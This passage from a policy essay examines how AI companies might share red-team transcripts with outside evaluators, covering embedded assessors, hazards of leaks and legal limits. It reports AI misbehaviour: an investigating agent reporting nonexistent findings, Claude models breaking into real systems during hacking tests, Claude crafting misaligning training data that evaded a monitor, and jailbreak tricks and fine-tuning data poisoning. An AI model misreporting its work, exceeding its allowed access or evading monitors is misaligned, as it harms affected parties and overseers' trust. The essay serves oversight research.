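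The transcripts were also long, many of them running to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. At 250 words a minute, a person would take about 50 hours to read a million tokens. The investigators therefore had AI agents do most of the reading, using roughly $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and made mistakes. One agent reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR did not notice the model lying about its findings, but was not confident that it would have noticed. A university group with the same files and an ordinary budget would have been limited to a small sample.

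Before the work began, OpenAI agreed that METR could describe the general scope and terms of the investigation, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property, and METR paraphrased some of the others. METR said that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to the report's conclusions.

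METR accepted no payment besides the credits. But it acknowledged that its report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this concern had influenced judgement calls during drafting and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions. Still, any evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill to get more transcripts has a reason to soften its criticism of that company.

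### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with nearly the same access as its staff. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for such access because some problems arise long before a model is finished. The behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack began much earlier in development, so tests on the final version could not have caught it. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to bring in evaluators with employee-level access.

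Anthropic began with METR. Six METR staff have workspace and equipment at the company, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that METR publishes its own results and that Anthropic has no veto over its conclusions. Anthropic can, however, require narrow redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names two other evaluators, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic's evaluators other than METR have less access and more limited rights to publish.

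METR published two documents about Anthropic three weeks later. The terms for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) let Anthropic redact any non-public information. METR could say whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR was still free to state its main conclusions about risk.

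In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic might not have wanted the second conclusion published, and a company with a veto could have blocked it. Without the evidence, however, readers know that METR and Anthropic disagree but have little basis for deciding who is right.

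On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms, and two of the assessors have published their own accounts. The table shows what each assessor has agreed to do in its first phase.

| Assessor | Question | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, with six staff for four months | Do models try to subvert their developers' control, and would anyone notice? | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, test results and behaviour that monitors flagged |
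| Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models | What is going wrong during training? | Models' internals |
| METR | Did a model misbehave during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in ways that its tests missed? | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, for six weeks from early December | How well do OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception? | Selected tests, a handful of models and many transcripts from earlier training and test runs |

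The assessors write their own reports, but OpenAI can limit what goes in them. Under Apollo Research's terms, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research also cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently, though it can say when OpenAI declines to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement.

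Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a stricter limit on publication. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but cannot publish results about such models. For released models, Transluce has editorial control, subject to OpenAI's requests to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI also approves the staff Transluce sends.

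Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted findings, so at least one body above the company's management will see what the public report leaves out.

OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company's principles for outside assessments include time to fix findings before they are published. A delay makes sense for a jailbreak that still works, but less so for a finding that the company's tests were badly designed, since attackers gain little from knowing that and customers may want to know before they use the model.

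The pilots fall short of the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes them as much more restrictive than that, and Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to offer this access, but agrees that it has not kept the pledge.

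The pilots also mostly cover how models behave during training and inside the company. An assessor looking for deception may read thousands of transcripts without opening any from the biology red team. None of the four assessments seems designed to evaluate the quality of OpenAI's misuse testing.

### Who is left out

Only a small number of people have the most access. Anthropic has six METR staff in its offices, Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI, and three people investigated the Hugging Face attack. The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, by comparison, has licensed its data to hundreds of scholars. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI companies, because embedded evaluators see far more sensitive material than forum posts. But a lecturer who suspects that a company's refusal rate is wrong has no standard way to apply for access. The lecturer can use the old open datasets,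 test the public version of the model or try to get a job with one of the evaluators.

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators at OpenAI, thinks relying on a few trusted people is a mistake at this stage. Writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) says it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies. An auditor needs a clear claim and an agreed way to test it, but companies rarely make such claims about the risk of losing control of AI, and there is no settled method for measuring that risk. Cotra concludes that the field cannot develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement.

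Much of this argument carries over to misuse testing. Trajectory Labs and Anthropic drew different conclusions from the same sessions with Fable 5.1. A third evaluator would add one more opinion, but if 50 researchers could read the sessions, they might work out a definition of a successful break that others could use. Licensing would suit this purpose better than embedding, even if each reader saw much less.

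Companies have good reasons to limit how many outsiders read transcripts, and the most serious is security. METR (2026) reported in August that it had had two near-misses that year. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by accident. The attempt failed, and METR believes that the attackers got no sensitive information in either case. METR routinely handles AI companies' secrets, and many university departments would be easier targets. This is a strong argument against sending transcripts to hundreds of laptops, but a weaker one against letting more people read them on the company's own equipment, as METR's staff at Anthropic can.

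Staff time also limits access. OpenAI's researchers answered questions and assembled new datasets for three visitors while the company was still investigating the attack. The company could not do that for hundreds of academics. A custodian can avoid much of this work by preparing one collection and offering it on standard terms, as Cambridge does. Charnock and colleagues likewise suggest that common standards would save companies and evaluators time negotiating.

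Companies have a commercial reason to restrict access to raw chains of thought, because a rival could learn from them how a company trains its models, or train its own model to imitate them. Anthropic told METR that it aimed its redactions at information that could accelerate other developers. But many red-team transcripts consist of a tester's prompts to a released model and the replies that any customer would have seen. A rival can get similar replies by paying for an account, so the commercial case for keeping those transcripts secret is weak. The better reason for caution is uplift, the help that transcripts could give someone who wants to cause harm.

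## How the hazards of transcripts differ from those of forum posts

The Cambridge licence mainly protects the people who wrote the posts, since most of the posts are already public. Red-team transcripts can do harm in more ways, and removing names prevents only one of them.

### Five hazards in a transcript

Some transcripts contain instructions that would help a reader cause harm, such as a laboratory protocol or a program that exploits a software flaw. Forum posts can contain such instructions too. CrimeBB has much more of this material than ExtremeBB, including thousands of posts with tutorials on a single type of fraud. But criminals posted those tutorials for other criminals, so many of the people most likely to use them have already had the chance.

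Transcripts of successful tests also contain methods for defeating safeguards. Ahmad and colleagues report that testers of OpenAI's DALL-E image generators got past the defences against sexual images with "visual synonyms", words for innocent things that look like forbidden ones. OpenAI strengthened the defences before release. Hacking forums probably contain similar tricks for beating spam filters and fraud checks, so CrimeBB shares this hazard to some extent.

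Red-team transcripts and forum posts both contain personal data. A custodian can replace a tester's name with a code, but some records identify people in other ways. Testers of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can speak, found that it sometimes imitated their voices, and anyone who knows a tester might recognise the voice in a recording. Testers agreed to take part, unlike forum users and ordinary chatbot users. A company that added chatbot users' conversations to its red-team collection would therefore have much the same privacy problem as Cambridge.

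Transcripts can also contain trade secrets, which are rare in posts copied from public forums. A transcript might reveal a model's raw chain of thought, for example, or the abilities of an unreleased model. Ahmad and colleagues note that testers who see a model early may gain an advantage in their own research or business, so even a licensee who leaks nothing could benefit unfairly.

Finally, a misuse evaluation loses its value once models train on its questions, a hazard with no real equivalent in forum data. Suppose a model gives harmful help on 10% of a test's prompts and 10% of similar requests from the public. If the developer trains the model to refuse a random half of the test's prompts, and the model learns nothing more general, its score falls to 5% but the public is no safer. This could happen by accident if someone posts a leaked test on a website that the developer later collects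 for training.

### What happens after a leak

| Hazard | Who a leak harms | What would limit the harm | How long the hazard lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful instructions | Strangers | Protecting the target, for instance by fixing the software flaw | Weeks for some software flaws, perhaps decades for a laboratory protocol |
| Methods that defeat safeguards | Strangers, and the company | Fixing the model | Until the fix, or indefinitely for models people have downloaded |
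| Personal data | The tester or user | Very little | Often a lifetime |
| Trade secrets | The company | Legal action against whoever uses them | Until rivals catch up |
| Test questions | Anyone who relies on the test | Writing new questions | Until the new test is ready |

The people most at risk from a leak of ExtremeBB are the forum users in it, and removing usernames in advance would reduce that risk. A leaked laboratory protocol would instead put strangers at risk who appear nowhere in the file, so the custodian has no details of theirs to remove and nobody can ask for their consent.

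The hazards also change differently over time. Forum data soon becomes less useful for research, but an old username can still expose someone. Most of the danger from a jailbreak transcript ends once the company fixes the model, while the transcript remains useful for checking the company's published score. A custodian can therefore wait for the fix before licensing the transcript.

Forum posts were also public before Cambridge copied them, whereas few outsiders have seen a company's transcripts. Bloomfield and colleagues want to control only a narrow set of newly created biological data, before it becomes generally available to AI developers. By that reasoning, unpublished transcripts are a better candidate for control than forum posts, but only if they contain something people could not already get.

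### What a leak adds

The marginal risk of a leak is the risk it adds beyond that from information people can already find or get from a model. Suppose *n* people want to cause some harm, and each would succeed with probability *p*₀ without the leaked data and *p*₁ with it. The leak then adds *n*(*p*₁ − *p*₀) expected successes, plus any by people who would not otherwise have tried. A frightening document can add almost no risk if *p*₀ is close to *p*₁.

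For instructions in a forum post, the two probabilities are nearly equal as long as the forum is online. But a leak of the whole database considerably increases the risk that someone exposes the forum's users by matching their accounts.

A transcript from a patched model is harder to judge. The jailbreak no longer works on that model, but it may still work on another company's, and the transcript still contains the answer. If a search engine or an unguarded model would supply the same answer, the leak adds little risk. Someone with an unguarded model also has little need for a jailbreak, and such models are fairly easy to get. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) note in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that people can often cheaply retrain open-weight models (those that anyone can download) to undo their safeguards.

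Novel technical content is the worst case. If a model works out an unpublished step in a dangerous procedure, *p*₀ may be close to zero, and *p*₁ could be much higher for a reader with the skill to use the step. The gap would narrow once open-weight models could work out the same step, and Maiwald and colleagues suggest that these models may spread the dangerous abilities of leading models within a few months. The custodian would also have to notice that the step was new, and Ahmad and colleagues expect that judging how risky a reply is will take more expertise as models improve.

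Marginal risk is useful for assessing a single leak, but it could mislead custodians who use it as a rule for releasing data. Each custodian could argue that its transcripts add little because people can get the same material from other custodians. If they all released transcripts for this reason, they would be partly responsible for making the material easy to get. Transcripts that add little individually may also add a lot together, because the custodian has already found and sorted them.

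### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI models help novices beyond what the internet provides. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together represent the process of making a harmless virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025 with their safety classifiers off. Participants received no protocol and had to work out which materials they needed.

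Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), though this could be chance (*P* = 0.059). Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks after the fact and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the tasks they didn't finish.

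This is only weak evidence that the models didn't help, because so few people in either group finished. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted completion rates of 27% with AI and 12% without, but both groups did much worse.

The trial provides even less evidence about current models, because most of it took place before GPT-5 came out. Participants began with models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, which often gave them wrong DNA sequences and reagents. Later models may well make fewer of these mistakes, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. The trial also did not test skilled users. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that AI could let a sophisticated actor explore and improve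 dangerous designs substantially faster.

A transcript should help a reader less than a model would in one respect, because the reader cannot ask it a follow-up question or show it a photograph of a failed experiment. But many participants struggled to get accurate answers out of the models, and Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise wrong ones. A transcript from an expert tester contains the answers the expert managed to get, often with a score and a note on how good they were, and those notes could be the most dangerous part of the record for a novice.

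Hong and colleagues recorded the participants' chats, but their data-availability statement lists only two planning documents. The chats would be good to license because other researchers could use them to study why the AI group failed so often, and because the chats are probably less dangerous than transcripts of a company's own biology tests.

### Transcripts as training data

A leak could also help someone train a model. The main evidence that restricting data can limit what a model learns comes from biological models such as ESM3 and Evo 2, whose developers left out virus data.

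According to Maiwald and colleagues, the open version of ESM3 became substantially worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, but hardly worse on other proteins. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues left viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals and plants) out of Evo 2's training data. The model predicted those viruses' genomes poorly, and its scores did not correlate with the measured fitness of mutated proteins from human viruses. But without a version of Evo 2 trained on the full data, it is hard to say how much of this was due to the exclusion.

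Maiwald and colleagues avoided this problem by training protein models with and without viral data, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They measured how well each model's ranking of mutations matched laboratory results. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 with the full data but by only 0.071 without viral proteins. For other proteins, the gain was almost the same with or without viral data. But most of the loss from excluding viral data was in retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, with almost none in the family that includes influenza.

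Maiwald and colleagues also reversed the protection by training the filtered models on the missing sequences, which recovered the lost performance for at most about $80 of computing time. An attacker may not need all of the missing data. In one experiment in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025), researchers trained Evo 2 on viruses related to a species they had held back. After less than an hour of training on one high-end chip, the model could predict the held-back species as well as it predicted harmless DNA. Filtering therefore provides little protection when attackers can get the missing data or something close to it. This strengthens the case for controlling data before it becomes public, but a custodian that removes only the worst items may gain less than it expects.

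Less of this applies to red-team transcripts, because collections of them are usually much smaller. Maiwald and colleagues cite a study in which a language model needed further training on up to 305 million tokens to recover dangerous knowledge that its developers had filtered out. If the chats in Anthropic's open collection from 2022 average 1,000 tokens, the collection totals about 39 million. Agent transcripts can run to millions of tokens each, so a few hundred could reach 305 million, although much of that text would be routine. With a small collection, the greater danger is probably that people will read it, rather than train a model on it.

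A model could also learn from transcripts to comply with harmful requests. This takes much less data, so an attacker could write enough examples without a leak, and a leak would add little.

A model might learn bad behaviour even from text that looks harmless. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) told Claude to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned (behaving in ways its developers did not intend). The data also had to pass a safety monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. Claude could practise against the monitor, and after enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play.

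Red-team transcripts also often contain fiction and role-play, because testers use them to get round refusals. A custodian therefore can't assume that transcripts are safe to train on just because they pass a screen for harmful content. But in the experiment, Claude was trying to produce this effect and could practise on the monitor, whereas testers have a different aim. So although the experiment is good evidence that such data can exist, it is weak evidence that ordinary transcripts would have the same effect.

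Testing the whole collection by training a model on it may not reveal the hazard. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on examples of cheating at programming tasks. It gave misaligned replies 7% of the time, about the same as before the training. When they mixed in clean examples so that only 20% of the data showed cheating, the rate rose to 16%, but only when the model received the instructions that had accompanied the cheating. A custodian who tests the undiluted data could therefore find nothing and license it to someone who then mixes it with ordinary chats.

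Transcripts could also end up in a future model's training data if a licensee posted them online. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) suggests that models may be more likely to misbehave if most of the text about AI in their training data shows it misbehaving. One collection would be a tiny part of that text, so this is a minor reason for secrecy. Still, the Cambridge licence was not designed for this risk, since its rule on published models is about models that repeat the posts.

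### The case for sharing most transcripts

Many transcripts are refusals or harmless failures. In Anthropic's harmful-request tests, Fable 5.1 gave some harmful help in only about one reply in 20 through the API, and in far fewer on the website. Expert testers keep trying until something works, so their collections probably contain a larger share of successes. Refusals can still contain test questions and personal data, and a long run of failures shows an attacker what not to try. Even so, it would be hard to justify restricting a whole collection because one record in 20 is dangerous.

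Secrecy can also hide poor testing. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic found that Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in July. In August, while preparing transcripts to share with METR, it found a set that the search had missed, which led it to a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

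While preparing to share transcripts with one trusted outside evaluator, Anthropic found the fourth incident, which its own search had missed. Because the company found the incident itself and planned to share the transcripts with only one evaluator, this is not evidence that hundreds of academics need access. The larger scan suggests that a company can screen a very large collection if it wants to, but the scan checked for internet access, not dangerous content, so it doesn't show how many transcripts would be safe to share.

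Companies have a stronger interest in secrecy than Cambridge does, because a transcript can embarrass the company that holds it. An embarrassing forum post reflects badly on the person who wrote it, and the Centre loses nothing by letting academics read it. Charnock and colleagues list reputational damage from worrying model behaviour among the security risks of giving evaluators more access, alongside leaks that would help attackers. Reputational damage should be treated separately from those leaks, because it may be the right consequence of a badly designed test.

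Companies do not always use their power to hide bad news. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report, but Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions. However, the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's own report, so the company had already decided what they would see.

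## Material that no licence can make lawful to share

A data-sharing agreement binds the people who sign it, but it cannot waive criminal, export or secrecy law. A custodian therefore has to remove any material it may not lawfully hold or send before it sorts the rest by how dangerous it is.

The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre avoids much of this problem by never downloading images. An AI company has less choice, because its testers may have produced illegal material before the company considered sharing transcripts. The law also differs between countries, so a transcript that is legal for the company to hold could be illegal for a licensee in another country to receive.

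### Information useful to terrorists

Section 58 of the UK's *Terrorism Act 2000* makes it a crime to collect, record or possess information of a kind likely to be useful to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism. Viewing it online also counts, so a custodian can't avoid the offence by keeping the file on its own server and letting licensees read it there. The courts have limited the offence to information of practical use. This excludes most of the argument and abuse on extremist forums, but a transcript in which a model explains how to build a bomb could easily qualify.

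The Act allows a defence of reasonable excuse and lists academic research as an example. A doctoral student who reads the transcript for a thesis should be covered. A company's own tester is not doing academic research, and an evaluator at a nonprofit may not be either, so they would have to show another reasonable excuse. A licence that names the project is useful evidence of a licensee's purpose, but it isn't conclusive, because someone could sign it and then keep the file for another reason.

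The University of Edinburgh's *Counter terrorism and security* very strongly advises staff and students to get ethics approval before they access such material, and to keep it in the university's secure storage. A custodian could require both, which would also give an honest licensee a paper trail.

The defence exists only in UK law. Another country may have a similar offence with no explicit exception for research, so a licensee there needs local legal advice before the custodian sends anything.

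### Child sexual abuse material

Making, possessing or distributing child sexual abuse images is a crime in the UK, and the government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) confirms that this includes images made with AI. English law has a defence of "legitimate reason" for possessing such an image but not for making one, and the courts treat knowingly downloading a copy as making it. A licensee who downloaded a collection knowing that it contained these images could therefore commit the more serious offence of making them.

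The same law has obstructed safety testing. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) describes companies as "legally blocked" from testing whether a model can produce this material, or at significant legal risk if they do. *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that most have relied on indirect and imperfect methods.

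Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law in April, lets ministers make regulations that give authorised testers a defence. Ministers could attach conditions to an authorisation, suspend or withdraw it, charge fees, and make breaching the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. AISI expects a small number of testers, and the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* mentions AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation.

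Section 111 came into force on June 29, 2026, but it is only a power to make regulations. Parliament has to approve them, and there seem to be none yet. Nobody can use the defence until regulations are in force and ministers have authorised a tester under them.

Even a working scheme may not allow transcripts to be licensed. The defence can cover activities in the course of testing technology or in connection with it. A second authorised tester who checked the first one's results might qualify, but an academic who wanted to study how testers phrase their prompts probably would not. AISI also says that the conditions should prevent sensitive content from leaking, which is hard to reconcile with sending out copies. The scheme does not extend to section 58, because the Act's list of offences includes none related to terrorism. Someone testing whether a model gives bomb-making instructions still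 has to rely on having a reasonable excuse.

Deleting the images may not be enough. Two other parts of the Act had not come into force by August 2026 but could make some text illegal:

- Section 75 extends the existing offence of possessing a "paedophile manual" to advice on creating abuse images.
- Section 72 makes it an offence to possess a "thing" made or adapted for creating them, and a thing can be "information in electronic form". The maximum sentence is five years.

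The government says the second offence is aimed at offenders who optimise models to produce abuse images and will not criminalise developers. But both sections arguably cover a prompt that reliably makes an image generator produce such images. The defences include legitimate reason for the manual offence and crime prevention for the second, but no custodian should want its licensees to be the first to test them in court. Excluding the prompts along with the images would be safer.

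An American custodian can't rely on US court rulings to decide what it may share abroad. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) describes how US and UK law differ on these images, and a licensee in London has to obey the stricter UK rule.

### Nuclear secrets

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 covers information about the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, and about producing the material they need. This information is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, unless the government has declassified it. The Act has no defence for research. On a literal reading, if a model worked out a new weapon detail, that detail would be a government secret stored on the company's servers.

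It is unclear how far the government could enforce this against a private company, and a company would be unwise to test the question by sharing transcripts. In 1979 the government got a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. It dropped the case after another publication printed similar information, so the higher courts never settled the question.

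Only people with a government clearance can lawfully receive such information, which rules out almost every academic licensee and practically all of those abroad. The custodian should leave these transcripts to the US Department of Energy, whose National Nuclear Security Administration is authorised to do this work and has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks since 2024.

### Personal data

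UK and EU data protection law regulates the sharing of information about identifiable people but does not generally forbid it. The law still applies to a record after a tester's name is replaced with a code, if the custodian keeps the list of codes. The custodian needs a legal basis for sharing the record and should remove personal details that the research doesn't need.

With suitable safeguards, a custodian can usually use data for research even if it collected the data for another purpose, and can keep it for longer than it otherwise could. Sending the data abroad is harder because, if the licensee's country does not have officially recognised protections, the custodian usually needs another legal route, such as standard clauses that both sides sign. These clauses are an exception to the general rule that a contract cannot make unlawful sharing lawful.

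### Technical information and foreign nationals

US export controls apply to information as well as goods. *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, a report for Congress (Gottron and Shea, 2012), explains that the Commerce Department controls technical information on listed technologies, including many dangerous pathogens and toxins. Breaking the rules can lead to fines or prison.

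Giving such information to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export, unless that person is a permanent resident. A custodian in California that licenses files to a laboratory in Boston may therefore have to consider the nationality of every student who will read them.

The main exemption is for fundamental research, whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. Research can stay exempt if it is reviewed to protect trade secrets or patents, but it can lose the exemption if someone has the right to block publication on security grounds. Publicly available information is also exempt. The government rewrote the definitions in 2016 but kept these basic rules.

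This is a problem for licensing because the restrictions a custodian imposes to make the data safer can bring it under export control. Cambridge mostly avoids this because it copies public posts, but a company's unpublished transcripts have no such protection.

Most red-team transcripts would need no export licence. A transcript about scams or hate speech, for example, contains no listed technology. The export rules matter for transcripts with technical details about listed pathogens, weapons and some hacking tools. These are also the transcripts that outside experts most need to check.

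### The bird-flu papers of 2011

In 2011 the US government tried to do for two scientific papers roughly what a custodian would do for transcripts, and it failed.

The papers were about H5N1, a bird flu that rarely infects people but often kills those it infects. By May 2012 the World Health Organization had confirmed 604 human cases and 357 deaths. Two groups funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka led one group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and Ron Fouchier the other at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam. The NIH did not realise that the results could be misused until the groups sent their papers to *Nature* and *Science*.

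The government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review the papers. In late 2011 the board recommended publishing the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It also urged the government to find a secure way to share those details with scientists who needed them. The journals' editors would consider omitting the details only if such a system existed, according to NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012). In December officials said they would try to set one up.

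In January, 36 leading flu researchers agreed to stop this kind of work for 60 days while governments decided what to do. In February, most experts at a World Health Organization meeting in Geneva thought that removing details from the papers and sharing them with a select group would not work, as CIDRAP News reported in *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study*. The Poultry Site's *Consensus Reached over H5N1 Research at WHO Meeting* (2012) adds that the group saw how difficult it would be to create and regulate such a system quickly.

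When the board met again on March 29 and 30, it asked about the system. Officials said they had not identified one but were still looking. The board then unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and voted 12 to 6 to publish the data and methods in Fouchier's after further revision. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

The board's change of mind has two explanations. In NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority concluded that the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term, that the data could help officials watch for dangerous strains, and that withholding it could damage international cooperation. The board had also learned that Fouchier's virus did not kill ferrets that caught it through the air. The six dissenters thought his paper would still directly enable misuse.

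Board members who spoke to the press put more weight on the lack of a system for sharing the papers' details. "The government led us to understand that there would be a way," Michael Imperiale said in WGBH's *Bird Flu Studies Mired in Export Control Law Limbo* (2012). Another member said the board would have preferred to stick with redaction, according to CTV News' *U.S. board urge limits on data in Dutch bird flu study*. Both explanations are probably right. The papers seemed less dangerous than before, and without such a system the board could no longer recommend a compromise between publishing them and withholding them from everyone.

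### Legal and practical obstacles

The board's own documents do not settle which obstacle stopped the system. NSABB wrote that it raised complex questions, "many of them legal issues", without naming a law. Gottron and Shea's report for Congress is more specific:

| Obstacle | Kind | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Legal | Withholding details for security reasons could end the research exemption, so foreign scientists might need export licences to see them |
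| An international agreement on flu samples | Legal and diplomatic | Countries that supplied samples might see the restriction as a breach and send fewer |
| No government authority over the journals | Legal | *Nature* and *Science* could have published anyway |
| Nobody to hold the details | Practical | The government would have had to choose a custodian and build the storage |
| No agreed way to vet readers | Practical | Someone had to judge current and future applicants from many countries |
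| Informal sharing | Practical | Scientists discuss unpublished work at conferences, and there was no agreed penalty for passing on the details |

CTV News reported that export law would have made it impossible to share the details of redacted papers. This is probably too strong, because governments can grant export licences. CIDRAP News reported in *Export controls still blocking publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* that the Dutch government was still restricting Fouchier's paper in April, after the US board had backed publication. The Dutch government then granted him a licence. Gottron and Shea thought that enough federal money might overcome the obstacles, since the government already vetted scientists who handled dangerous pathogens. The law seems to have made it impractical to improvise a system for sharing the details in four months, and nobody had built one beforehand.

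An AI company is better placed here because no journal is waiting for its answer, so it can vet readers and apply for export licences before it offers anyone the data. It also holds the only copies, unless the data leaks. But the same export controls would apply to it, and its licensees would probably come from many countries.

US policy has changed since 2012, mostly in how it deals with experiments. Under a 1985 presidential directive, the results of fundamental research should be open, and the government should classify any it has to restrict, which left little room for controlled access. In March 2012 the government told agencies to look for dangerous projects early. NIH checked 785 projects and flagged ten. If an agency couldn't reduce the risk in other ways, it could ask for voluntary redaction, classify the work or stop funding it. In November the board drafted criteria for restricting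 future flu findings, but considered the design of an access system beyond the scope of its report.

A broader policy, published in 2024, was due to replace the 2012 rules on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. Neither the 2024 policy nor the order created the system the board had asked for. Both mainly cover laboratory work with pathogens, so they would rarely determine whether a company may share a transcript. A custodian with biology transcripts should still check which policy is in force, particularly if its testers or licensees have federal funding.

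### Exclude, hand over or proceed

A custodian can put every transcript through the same legal checks before anyone assigns it to a tier:

1. Look for child sexual abuse images, and for prompts or instructions that would produce them. Staff who find any should stop, make no copies (even to ask a lawyer about them) and report the material to the police or whichever body local law specifies. Exclude it from the collection, and leave further testing to authorised testers where the law provides for them.
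2. Look for information about nuclear weapons. If it is not clearly public already, hand the transcript to the Department of Energy, or its equivalent elsewhere, and leave it out unless the department clears it.
3. Check the rest against the export-control lists. If a transcript contains listed information, get the necessary export licences or offer it only to people who don't need one. Otherwise exclude it.
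4. Look for information that would help a terrorist. Proceed only if the custodian has a lawful reason to hold it and the licensee has a defence in the country where they will read it.
5. Look for personal data. Remove what the research doesn't need, then proceed once there is a legal basis for sharing the rest and, if it is going abroad, for the transfer.

The first two checks depend mainly on the transcript, so the custodian can do them once. The others also depend on the licensee, so the custodian has to repeat them for each applicant. Suppose a transcript shows a model explaining how to make a simple bomb but contains nothing that is on the export lists. A doctoral student in Leeds could probably receive it for a thesis. A security consultant in the same city might not have a good enough excuse, and for a student in Lyon the custodian would need advice on French law.

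The custodian should publish how many transcripts it removed at each step and under which law. Otherwise a company could call an embarrassing transcript illegal, and no licensee could check. The body that receives any transcripts handed over could confirm how many there were without revealing their contents.

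## Sorting transcripts into tiers

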